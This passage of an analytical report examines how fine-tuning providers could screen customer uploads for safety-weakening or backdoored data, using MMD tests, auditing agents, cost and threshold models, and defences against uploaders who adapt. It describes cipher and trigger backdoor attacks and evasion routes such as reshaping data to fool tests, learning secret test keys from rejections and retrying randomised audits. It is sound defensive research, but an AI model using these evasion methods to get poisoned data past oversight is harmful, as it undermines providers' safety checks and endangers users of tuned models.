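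Tests on scores avoid this problem. Averaging scores takes time proportional to the size of the upload, and higher criticism adds only a sorting step. An MMD whose kernel compares a short list of features also takes time proportional to the amount of data, because the provider can average the features in each collection and compare the two averages. Most of the time is then spent running a model over every example. At the speed that Kowal and colleagues measured for the projection difference, scoring an upload of 100,000 examples would take about four hours on the same hardware.

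## What detection and false alarm rates are reached, and what do they cost a provider?

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which researchers screened fine-tuning uploads with an MMD test and then trained a model on each upload to check the result. The closest trial of MMD was on customers' queries, and the studies that check their predictions against trained models use other methods.

### An MMD test on customers' queries

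Competitors can copy a hosted model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) used the MMD to look for such queries in a provider's traffic. They embedded a window of 1,500 queries with a small sentence encoder and averaged the squared MMD between it and each of 20 batches of ordinary queries. The detector raised an alarm if this average exceeded the 95th percentile of the distances between pairs of ordinary batches.

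Across 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries, the test flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. It flagged 59.0% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. At 5%, a window of 1,500 queries contains 75 from the attacker. The earlier MMD illustration predicts 50% power at about 83 attacker examples in 1,500, so its assumed constants were not far off for this kind of data. On five of the combinations, shrinking the window from 1,500 queries to 100 cut detection at 5% contamination from 74.4% to 1.2%.

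The 0.3% false alarm rate is probably so far below 5% because the threshold came from single comparisons, whereas each new window's score was an average of 20, which varies less. More importantly, the ordinary windows came from the same pool as the reference queries, so the test included no harmless data that differed from the reference. A provider therefore can't infer much from the 0.3% about how often such a test would flag a legitimate customer whose data does differ, such as a law firm.

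Liu, Guo and Dong also mixed attack queries into the reference pool. When these made up 5% of the pool, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows, up from 1.1%, because clean traffic no longer matched the reference. A provider that built its reference set from unchecked past uploads could have the same problem.

### Forecasts from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with what happened after training. Their benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, across 17 models and 32 datasets. A forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one kind of misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning does.

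In the paper's best method, a language model samples the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour in question arose in other training runs and how often the target model already shows it. On 426 held-out cases, this method reached an AUC of 0.801, while leading language models asked directly for a forecast reached 0.48 to 0.65. Differences between datasets explained more of the outcomes than differences between models or kinds of misbehaviour, which is encouraging for any check on the data.

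But the 426 cases came from only nine datasets, six of them versions of one chat collection. Each case also concerns a single kind of misbehaviour, so the AUC does not measure how well the test judges whole uploads. If a provider asked all 16 questions about each upload, with a 1% false alarm rate for each question, it would flag about 15% of harmless uploads, assuming independent errors.

Predicting how much safety a model will lose is even harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimated how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions. The rate was 40.75% before training. For data with no safety-related content, the method predicted 52.10% and the measured rate was 44.85%. For data that discussed safety topics, it predicted 47.25% and the measured rate was 41.85%. The method ranked the two datasets correctly, but the increases it predicted were about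 2.8 and 5.9 times the measured ones.

### What an auditing agent catches

The best measurements for deliberate attacks come from Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 tools for investigating a fine-tuning job and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested this agent on OpenAI models, using eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tunes. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits of every fine-tune, or 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false alarm rates.

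| Tools | Detected at 0% (%) | Detected at 1% (%) | Detected at 5% (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set of harmful prompts | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
| Dataset only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions to both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| The same, plus harmful prompts adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
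| All tools, including running code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

Only the dataset-only audit could run before training, because the other audits query the tuned model. The standard prompts detect little on their own because several of the tuned models misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger or uses a code. An agent that has read the dataset can work out which triggers or codes to try.

Reading examples one at a time can miss attacks that use few adversarial examples. In one attack, 10 of 1,000 examples were adversarial, so an agent that read 20 at random would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The agent began to detect this attack once it could summarise the whole dataset.

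OpenAI's moderation model did much worse, flagging no examples in most of the attack datasets. It flagged the most examples in two attacks built on HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset. In HelpSteer itself, it flagged 10.75% of examples, including a passage about the nature of death. In the dataset with 1% adversarial examples, none of the flagged examples was adversarial. A provider that rejected uploads with more than 10% flagged examples would have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the attacks.

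### Checks that come later

A provider that is willing to train the model first can compare it before and after. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) does this using the model's hidden states on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts, after filtering out changes that mostly reflect style. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, its score perfectly separated clean fine-tunes from those with 1% harmful medical advice in the data, and it did not react to a harmless legal persona. The AUC was only about 0.82 for another small model at 5% contamination, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when training used a very restricted form of LoRA. Parekh gives a false alarm rate below 2.5%, but derives it from setting the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average rather than from counting false alarms.

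The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two models' answers would not serve the same purpose, because it can also detect fine-tuning on ordinary text, as Gao and colleagues showed with Wikipedia.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) presents a check that runs even later, when customers send prompts to the tuned model. It targets attacks that teach a model a code and then use the code for harmful requests. The paper's benchmark, CIFR, covers seven such attacks and several harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-70B. The check is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the tuned model's hidden state at the end of each prompt.

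The probe correctly classified 96.8% to 100% of the encoded harmful prompts, depending on the code. Three of the codes were absent from its training data. A moderation model caught 0% to 0.2%, and a leading language model told to watch for codes caught 45.8% to 100%. The probe's accuracy on the harmless fine-tunes was 99.6% or higher. Its developers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The probe can protect a model that has passed every earlier check, but it doesn't help the provider decide whether to accept an upload.

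### How thin a 1% false alarm rate is

In the study by Egler and colleagues, a 1% false alarm rate means that one of 100 harmless audits was flagged. When the agent had all its tools, raising the threshold enough to remove that false alarm cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Letting the agent run code appears to have raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false alarm rate, but by less than one percentage point at 5%. Such jumps come from one or two harmless audits that happened to score high.

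Those 100 audits also covered just five datasets. Twenty audits of Alpaca show how consistent the agent is about Alpaca, not how it would treat the next customer. If ρ is the correlation between the results of audits of the same dataset, the 100 audits are worth about

100 / (1 + 19ρ)

independent ones. That is 15 if ρ is 0.3, and 5 if the agent always gives the same verdict on the same dataset.

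A provider can work out how many harmless datasets it needs. Suppose a test has a true false alarm rate f and the provider runs it on K independent harmless datasets. The probability of no false alarms is (1 − f)^K. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound,

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K) ≈ 3/K.

If a test raises no false alarms on five harmless datasets, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 100 datasets, the upper limit is about 3%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, the provider needs about 300 harmless datasets without a false alarm, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

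*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits finished models for poisoned training data. A threshold high enough to clear all 30 models in one clean group still flagged one of another 48 clean models. This is unsurprising, because zero false alarms in 30 models only rules out false alarm rates above about 10%. The study also repeated its tests with different random seeds and notes that repeated runs on the same models "are not independent tests".

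Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per fine-tune. At that price, training on 300 datasets to verify them would cost about $36,000 per base model, and training on 3,000 would cost about $360,000, not including safety testing. A provider's own costs would be lower.

### One bad upload in a thousand

Even with a reliable false alarm rate of 1%, most alarms would be false if bad uploads are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are attacks like those in the study. The test would wrongly flag about 999 harmless uploads and correctly flag at most 100 attacks. The true share of attacks is unknown, so 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption.

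| Audit | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Harmless uploads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 1% | 23 | 999 | 2.3% |
| Dataset only | 5% | 43 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| All tools | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| All tools | 5% | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% |

The full audit detects 56% of attacks, so its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.056% for half its flags to be right. Verifying that rate would take more than 5,000 harmless datasets. The same problem arises in detecting malicious software packages, where *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports its results at a 1% false alarm rate, but its developers tuned the detector to 0.1% for production. At 0.1%, the full audit would flag about 100 harmless uploads and could catch anywhere from 6 to 56 attacks.

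The share of correct flags could be higher if "bad" includes uploads that weaken safety by accident, because there may be many more of these than deliberate attacks. If 5,000 of the 100,000 uploads were bad and a test caught 23.1% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, 55% of its flags would be correct. But the detection rates above are for deliberate attacks, and the study counts Alpaca as harmless, although training on it can weaken a model's safety.

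### Choosing the threshold

A provider also has to decide what its mistakes cost. Let C_F be the cost of holding back a harmless upload and C_M the cost of letting a bad one through. If an upload has probability p of being bad, holding it back costs (1 − p)C_F on average and accepting it costs pC_M. The provider should therefore hold it back when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose a false alarm costs a provider $200 in staff time and lost business, and a missed attack costs $20,000. The provider should then hold back any upload with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. Both figures are invented, and the second could easily be far too low.

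With all tools, moving from no false alarms to 1% adds 50 attacks and 999 harmless uploads to the flagged group. About 5% of these extra flags are right, so the move is worthwhile. Going on to 5% adds only four more attacks and nearly 4,000 harmless uploads, which is 0.1% and not worth it. With the dataset alone, about 0.5% of the extra flags are right at either step, so the provider should stay at the strictest threshold. Total costs for the 100,000 uploads, taking the measured rates at face value and leaving out the cost of the audits, would be:

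| Audit | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | $1.64 million | $1.74 million | $2.14 million |
| All tools | $1.88 million | $1.08 million | $1.80 million |

With no screening, the 100 attacks would cost $2 million, so the dataset-only audit at a 5% false alarm rate is worse than nothing.

Audit costs can change the ranking. Egler and colleagues estimate that an audit in which the agent sees the dataset and can question both models costs about $1, less than 1% of the price of an average fine-tune. They also ran ten such audits and had another agent review them and investigate further, which detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. For a provider that most wants to avoid false alarms, this looks like the best result in the study, but it would cost over $10 per upload, or more than $1 million in all, and leave the provider no better off than with no screening.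 The provider would do better to save this audit for uploads that a cheaper test has flagged.

For a numerical score such as an MMD, the best threshold has a simple form under idealised assumptions. Suppose harmless uploads have scores with mean 0, bad ones have scores with mean d, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)],

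where π is the share of uploads that are bad. A d of 1.46 corresponds to the dataset-only audit's AUC of 0.849. With the costs above and π = 0.001, the threshold is 2.31, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of 20%. So an AUC that sounds respectable can leave four-fifths of the attacks undetected when they are rare.

### Who gets flagged, and how often

False alarms would affect some customers more than others. The auditing agent treated some harmless jobs as suspicious, including a fine-tune on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The tuned model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. The agent also gave high scores to a dataset on proteins and disease, which it mistook for false medical information, and it could treat a dataset of insecure code written for teaching as a source of exploits.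 A two-sample test would probably flag some of the same customers, since text in an unusual language or notation is far from most reference sets, and the test might have trouble distinguishing Kashmiri from a secret code.

If each upload had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who retrained a model every week would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the provider would have to lower the false alarm rate to about 0.02% per upload. This would greatly reduce the test's statistical power, and verifying the rate would require more than 15,000 harmless datasets.

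In practice the errors will be correlated, because a test on the data will give nearly the same answer every week if the data hardly change. Most customers will therefore never have a false alarm, and a few will have one every time. The provider could record that a person has cleared a dataset and test only the changes at the next upload.

Audits with a random element cause the opposite problem, because a bad upload can pass on a retry. If the full audit catches a bad upload 56.2% of the time, that upload has an 82% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, so a later pass should not automatically cancel an earlier failure. Honest customers can also fail by chance, like the OpenAI customer whose rerun of an old job failed a safety check.

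### What to do with a flagged upload

Most flags are false alarms, so holding back every flagged upload would mostly delay harmless ones. The CIFR study suggests using two thresholds, automatically rejecting uploads that score above the higher one and running further checks on those that score between the two.

A deeper audit is one such check. Suppose the provider runs the dataset-only audit first, at a 5% false alarm rate, and runs the full audit, at a 1% rate, only on the uploads flagged there. If the two audits made independent errors, they would together flag about 24 attacks and 50 harmless uploads, so about a third of the final flags would be right. The provider would need about 5,000 full audits instead of 100,000, but it would catch 24 attacks instead of 56, because the first stage misses more than half of them. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because both stages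 may flag the same unusual but harmless data.

The provider could instead train on the upload with safety examples mixed in. If this cost the customer the equivalent of $5 and prevented half the harm from a bad upload, it would be worthwhile for any upload with more than a 0.05% chance of being bad. Even the 5% threshold would then make sense for both audits in the table.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on many individual prompts. If the loss on each prompt is never negative and averages 0.1, as many as 10% of prompts could have a loss of 1. The provider should therefore also limit the share of safety prompts on which the model gets much worse.

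A provider can also drop the most suspicious examples and train on the rest. When *Follow the Gradient* removed a fifth of a large general dataset, the trained models largely kept or improved their abilities in areas such as coding, mathematics and medicine. Removing the same share of a small specialist dataset might hurt performance more.

Chen and colleagues tested filtering on 1,000 chat examples that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing the examples their forecasts flagged gave the smallest rise in misbehaviour on multiple-choice questions for all four models, with one tie. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the error bars.

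Human review is the most flexible response and probably the slowest. At half an hour per upload, reviewing the 1,022 uploads flagged by the dataset-only audit at a 1% false alarm rate would take 511 hours and find 23 attacks, or about 22 hours per attack. The full audit would reduce this to about nine hours per attack. Both figures assume that reviewers can recognise an attack from the data, which is doubtful when every example looks harmless. Reviewers would also need to see the results of tests on a trained model.

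## Can an uploader who knows about the test defeat it?

Most detection rates so far come from attacks that were not adapted to the test, so they are weak evidence of how well it would catch an uploader who knows how the screening works. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model trained on it. Evasion has a limit in theory, but a provider can only partly use that limit.

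### A limit on evasion

The limit depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Here an outcome is a whole dataset. Suppose that training on an attacker's dataset produces a harmful model with probability a, and that training on a harmless customer's dataset does so with probability b. The total variation distance between the attacker's datasets and the harmless ones then satisfies

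TV ≥ a − b.

To prove this, let h(D) be the probability that training on dataset D produces a harmful model. The average of h is a over the attacker's datasets and b over the harmless ones. Because h always lies between 0 and 1, these averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of datasets.

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time and harmless uploads cause safety loss 2% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of attack and harmless datasets is at least 0.88. Some test must then detect attacks at a rate at least 88 percentage points above its false alarm rate. *ASSET* (2023), which presents a defence against poisoned data, gives the standard form of this result, Le Cam's bound. If both kinds of dataset are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which here is at most 6%.

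An uploader can always evade every test by altering a harmful dataset until it follows the same distribution as harmless uploads, but training on it is then no more dangerous than training on a harmless upload. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proves that if single examples from two distributions are a total variation distance δ apart, altering δN of N examples on average is enough to make the datasets indistinguishable.

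The limit is weaker for unreliable attacks. An attack that succeeds one time in ten is only guaranteed to produce a distance of at least 0.08, and the attacker may be willing to try ten times.

### Why a provider may not find the difference

The proof also yields a test, in which the provider trains a model on the upload and checks whether the model is harmful. This test has power a and false alarm rate b, but it requires the training that the provider hoped to avoid by screening the data. If the harm appears only after a trigger, the provider also needs to know which prompts reveal it.

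Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove a similar result for image classifiers and turn it into a working test. They train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data. For a given image, they work out which labels are plausible under each model and flag the image if the two sets do not overlap. On two standard image collections, the error rates were at most 1.2 percentage points higher than those of the best existing defence, and sometimes slightly lower. However, some of the test images already carried the trigger. A provider that already had prompts containing the trigger for a language model could find the harm with an ordinary safety evaluation.

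To reach the limit from the data alone, a test would need to know both distributions and compare how probable the upload is under each. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) explains this and proves that no detector can do it for every attack. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for any detector there is a combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing, even if harmful and clean examples hardly overlap.

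Pichler and colleagues derive a minimum dataset size for detection when the number of possible examples is finite. Texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^500 possibilities. With single examples at a total variation distance of 0.9 or more, a universal detector with a 5% error rate would need around 10^249 examples. This is a worst case over every kind of clean data, and they stress that detection can still work in specific settings. A provider's test therefore has to assume something about the attack to be usable.

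An MMD test makes that assumption through its embedding and kernel, and the kernel alone can hide a large difference. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is always 0 in harmless data and always 0.01 in an attacker's data, and the other coordinates have the same distribution in both. That coordinate separates the two perfectly, so the total variation distance is 1. Yet with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD is at most 0.0001. Under the noise assumed earlier, the test would need more than 4,600 examples of each kind to have a 50% chance of flagging the attacker's data.

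### How much power two-sample tests lose

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, measured how such tests perform on data optimised to defeat them. The adversary could change every point in one of the two samples but none in the other. Each coordinate could move only slightly (by at most 0.05 in most experiments), so altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The adversary knew all the tests' parameters and attacked six tests at once, including the learned-kernel test from Liu, Xu and colleagues.

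The table shows the power of the tests, in percent, before and after these changes. Each test had a 5% false alarm rate. The combined test flags a difference if any of the six does.

| Data | Gaussian MMD | Learned-kernel MMD | Six tests combined | Robust kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 → 10 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 21 | 100 → 98 |
| Small photographs | 100 → 28 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 43 | 100 → 91 |
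| Particle physics | 100 → 0.2 | 100 → 3 | 100 → 42 | 53 → 23 |
| Synthetic clusters | 100 → 10 | 100 → 13 | 100 → 85 | 100 → 19 |
| High-dimensional Gaussian mixture | 100 → 8 | 100 → 26 | 100 → 73 | 61 → 0 |

On the particle-physics data, the Gaussian test ended up flagging two different distributions less often than it would flag two identical ones.

The last column shows their defence, which trains the kernel in alternating steps, first altering the training data to make the difference as hard as possible to detect, then adjusting the kernel to detect it anyway. The resulting robust kernel worked very well on both kinds of image, but on the particle-physics data and the Gaussian mixture it was poor even before any attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most heavily disguised training examples may have made learning too difficult, and that the kernel's weakness under attack may come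 from too little training data. A provider has few datasets known to cause harm, so it might well run short of training data too. Adding the robust kernel to the other six tests gave a combined power of 54% to 98% under attack.

None of these experiments used text, and the numbers probably don't carry over to it. The adversary could adjust each coordinate directly, whereas an uploader can only change the words, which moves many coordinates at once. The altered images also only had to pass the test. An uploader's examples must still weaken the model after training, and changes that hide them from a good test may remove much of that effect. On the other hand, an uploader doesn't have to keep the changes small and can write every example from scratch.

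Here too, a test's high power on ordinary data is probably no evidence of power against an uploader who adapts to it. The experiments also suggest that several tests can fail together if they all rely on similar features of the data.

### Tests that tolerate some corrupted data

Statisticians also use "robust" for tests that remain valid when someone has tampered with part of the data. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, let the user choose a number r and guarantee the false alarm rate even if up to r examples have arbitrary values. The test flags a difference if

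MMD > q + 2rΔ,

where q is the usual threshold from shuffling the labels and Δ is the most that changing one example can move the statistic. The factor of 2 is there because r corrupted examples can raise the MMD by up to rΔ and lower the shuffled threshold by as much again. With a Gaussian kernel, Δ is √2/n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

This protects honest customers from false alarms over a few stray examples, but it greatly reduces the test's power. With 1,000 examples on each side and r = 10, the threshold rises by 0.028. In the earlier illustration, the MMD between harmful and harmless examples was 0.32, so it would take about 89 harmful examples to shift an upload by 0.028. A tolerance designed for the ten worst possible examples therefore offsets the effect of 89 typical harmful ones. With r = 100 it offsets 894, and from r = 500 the test can't flag anything, because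 the threshold exceeds the largest possible MMD.

Schrab and Kim prove that this loss of power is largely unavoidable. Their test reliably detects an MMD above some constant times the larger of 1/√n and r/n, and no test can improve on this except in the constant. A test can therefore tolerate up to about √n corrupted examples without changing the rate at which its power grows. For an upload of 10,000 examples, that is about 100. By Souly and colleagues' formula, about 20 are enough for a backdoor that works half the time, so a provider that tolerated 100 would be accepting such attacks by design.

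Another experiment applied the test to text, using two samples of 1,000 film reviews, each review reduced to its word counts. Some reviews in one sample were replaced with random word counts. The ordinary MMD test rejected almost every time as soon as some reviews were corrupt. The robust versions, set to tolerate 100, 200 or 300 corrupted reviews, kept to the 5% false alarm rate up to that number, and at some point beyond it their rejection rate rose quickly to 100%. A rival method, which adds random noise to the statistic to protect privacy, also kept to the false alarm rate, but its rejection rate rose much more slowly.

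Such a test may be most useful for protecting the reference set. The r examples can be in either sample, so the guarantee also covers tampering with the provider's own collection. When Liu, Guo and Dong contaminated 5% of their reference pool, an ordinary MMD detector flagged most clean traffic.

It doesn't help the law firm, whose 500 summaries all differ a little from the reference set, because the guarantee covers large changes to a few examples, not small changes to all of them. Liu and Briol (2024) study whether data come from a mild perturbation of a statistical model, and show that existing kernel tests of fit are not robust to such perturbations. *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* designs a test for the worst case among all distributions within a given distance of the samples. Like the tolerance τ, this test allows a small shift in every example, which an uploader can also exploit.

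### Keeping part of the test secret

A provider may be able to protect a test by keeping part of it secret. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the adversary did less well when it knew the types of test but not their trained parameters or training data. The power of the learned kernel was then 56%, compared with 9% when the adversary knew those details too, and the power of the six tests combined was 75%, compared with 21%. The Gaussian kernel's power rose only from 10% to 15%, presumably because its single bandwidth leaves little to keep secret. Hiding only the reference examples gives little protection, since the altered data still lowered power when the tests used a fresh sample from the same source.

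*Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) builds the secret into the test. It starts from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples by ranking all their values together. This test can't distinguish a normal distribution centred on zero from one that produces only −15 and 15, because values from both rank equally high on average. With a million draws from each, the p-value was 0.99.

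Their remedy is to transform both samples with a secret function before testing them:

1. Draw nine random polynomials of degree up to 4, and draw new ones for each use.
2. Apply each polynomial to both samples and run the Mann–Whitney test on the results.
3. Convert the nine p-values to normal scores, add these up and divide by √9, which is known as Stouffer's method.

In simulations with 50 values on each side, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for tampered data and changed little for honest data. The secret functions still have to suit the data. If the tampered values lie at both extremes, an odd-degree polynomial keeps them there and the test still misses them.

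Stouffer's method also assumes independent p-values, but all nine come from the same data. If the scores had a correlation of 0.3, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would be about 19% in practice. A provider can avoid this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and recomputes the combined result each time.

The equivalent for the MMD is a random kernel, for instance one that compares embeddings along a few secret directions. Choosing these directions completely at random would make the test much weaker. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a test along the one direction that differs needs about 19 examples on each side for 50% power. Along a random direction, the squared shift is 4,096 times smaller on average, so the test needs about 76,000. The provider would do better to choose at random among directions it already knows predict harm. There may not be many of these,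 and if the model's weights are open, outsiders can look for them too.

### What repeated answers give away

An uploader can learn about a secret test from the provider's decisions to accept or reject datasets. Each decision carries at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the number of secret keys that fit what the uploader has seen. Twenty decisions could in principle single out one key among a million. Cheng and colleagues warn that their protection assumes all the learning is finished before anyone can query the model. An opponent who can alternate between training and querying may be able to infer whether the test accepted a tampered sample. Fine-tuning services allow this, since customers can upload data, try the tuned model and upload again. Yes-or-no answers alone have been enough to defeat a safety classifier for language models, according to the research round-up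 *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

Drawing a new key for every upload prevents this gradual leak, but a rejected bad upload can then pass on a retry by luck, as it can with randomised audits. Keeping one key per customer removes that luck, but each result can then give the uploader more information about the same key. Either way, the provider has to limit the number of attempts.

The more detail a provider gives about a test result, the faster an uploader can learn how to defeat the test. A distance reported to three decimal places can carry ten bits of information, and a list of the examples that set an upload apart shows the uploader which ones to change. That list is also the most helpful thing a provider could give an honest customer whose dataset has failed. One compromise is for staff to explain rejections to customers whose identity they have checked, but this is slow and expensive.

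### What the countermeasures cost honest customers

**Limits on resubmission** are a simple way to make it harder for uploaders to pass by chance or learn about the test from its results. Suppose a provider suspends any account flagged three times in a year. If false alarms were independent, a customer who retrains every week would have a 1.5% chance of being wrongly suspended within a year at a false alarm rate of 1%, and a 49% chance at a rate of 5%. In practice, the limits would mainly affect customers with unusual data, who would fail every time. Limits also work only if new accounts are hard to open, which requires identity checks that may be a burden for small customers.

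A provider could instead accept a flagged upload and quietly mix safety examples into the training, so that the uploader learns less about the test. But this would also alter honest customers' models without telling them, and they might notice only that the model performed worse than expected.

Random kernels make decisions less predictable for everyone. A harmless dataset near the threshold may pass one day and fail the next, for reasons the customer can't control or understand. Deriving the key from the file would make the result repeatable for that file, but any edit would produce a new random kernel.

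**Combined tests** force an uploader to satisfy several criteria at once. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the combination always kept more power than the Gaussian or learned-kernel MMD alone. But false alarms add up across tests, so to keep the overall rate at 5% with six independent tests, the provider would have to run each at about 0.85%, which lowers each test's power. Combining tests helps most when they measure different things, such as the average compliance shift, the extreme scores and the similarity among the examples, because six versions of the same comparison add false alarms without making evasion much harder.

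**Pooling uploads across accounts** addresses the patient attacker. If an attack produces a harmful model one time in ten, against 2% for harmless uploads, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one, against 18% for ten harmless uploads. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.47 for ten uploads together, up from at least 0.08 for one. Pooling also helps the MMD test. In the earlier illustration, 50% power at a squared MMD of 0.001 takes 466 examples in each sample. One upload of 50 examples is too small for that, but ten provide 500.

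To pool uploads, the provider has to know which accounts belong together. If it guesses from similarities in the data, fifty law firms that use the same contract software could look like one attacker with fifty accounts, and a single bad upload could cast suspicion on all of them. Pooling also requires the provider to keep some information from each upload, and Microsoft, for one, promises to keep nothing beyond the result of its evaluation. With a kernel based on a fixed list of features, the provider could store only each upload's size and feature averages, which are enough to compute the MMD for any group of accounts. Customers with confidential documents might still object, because averages over a small upload can reveal a lot about its contents.
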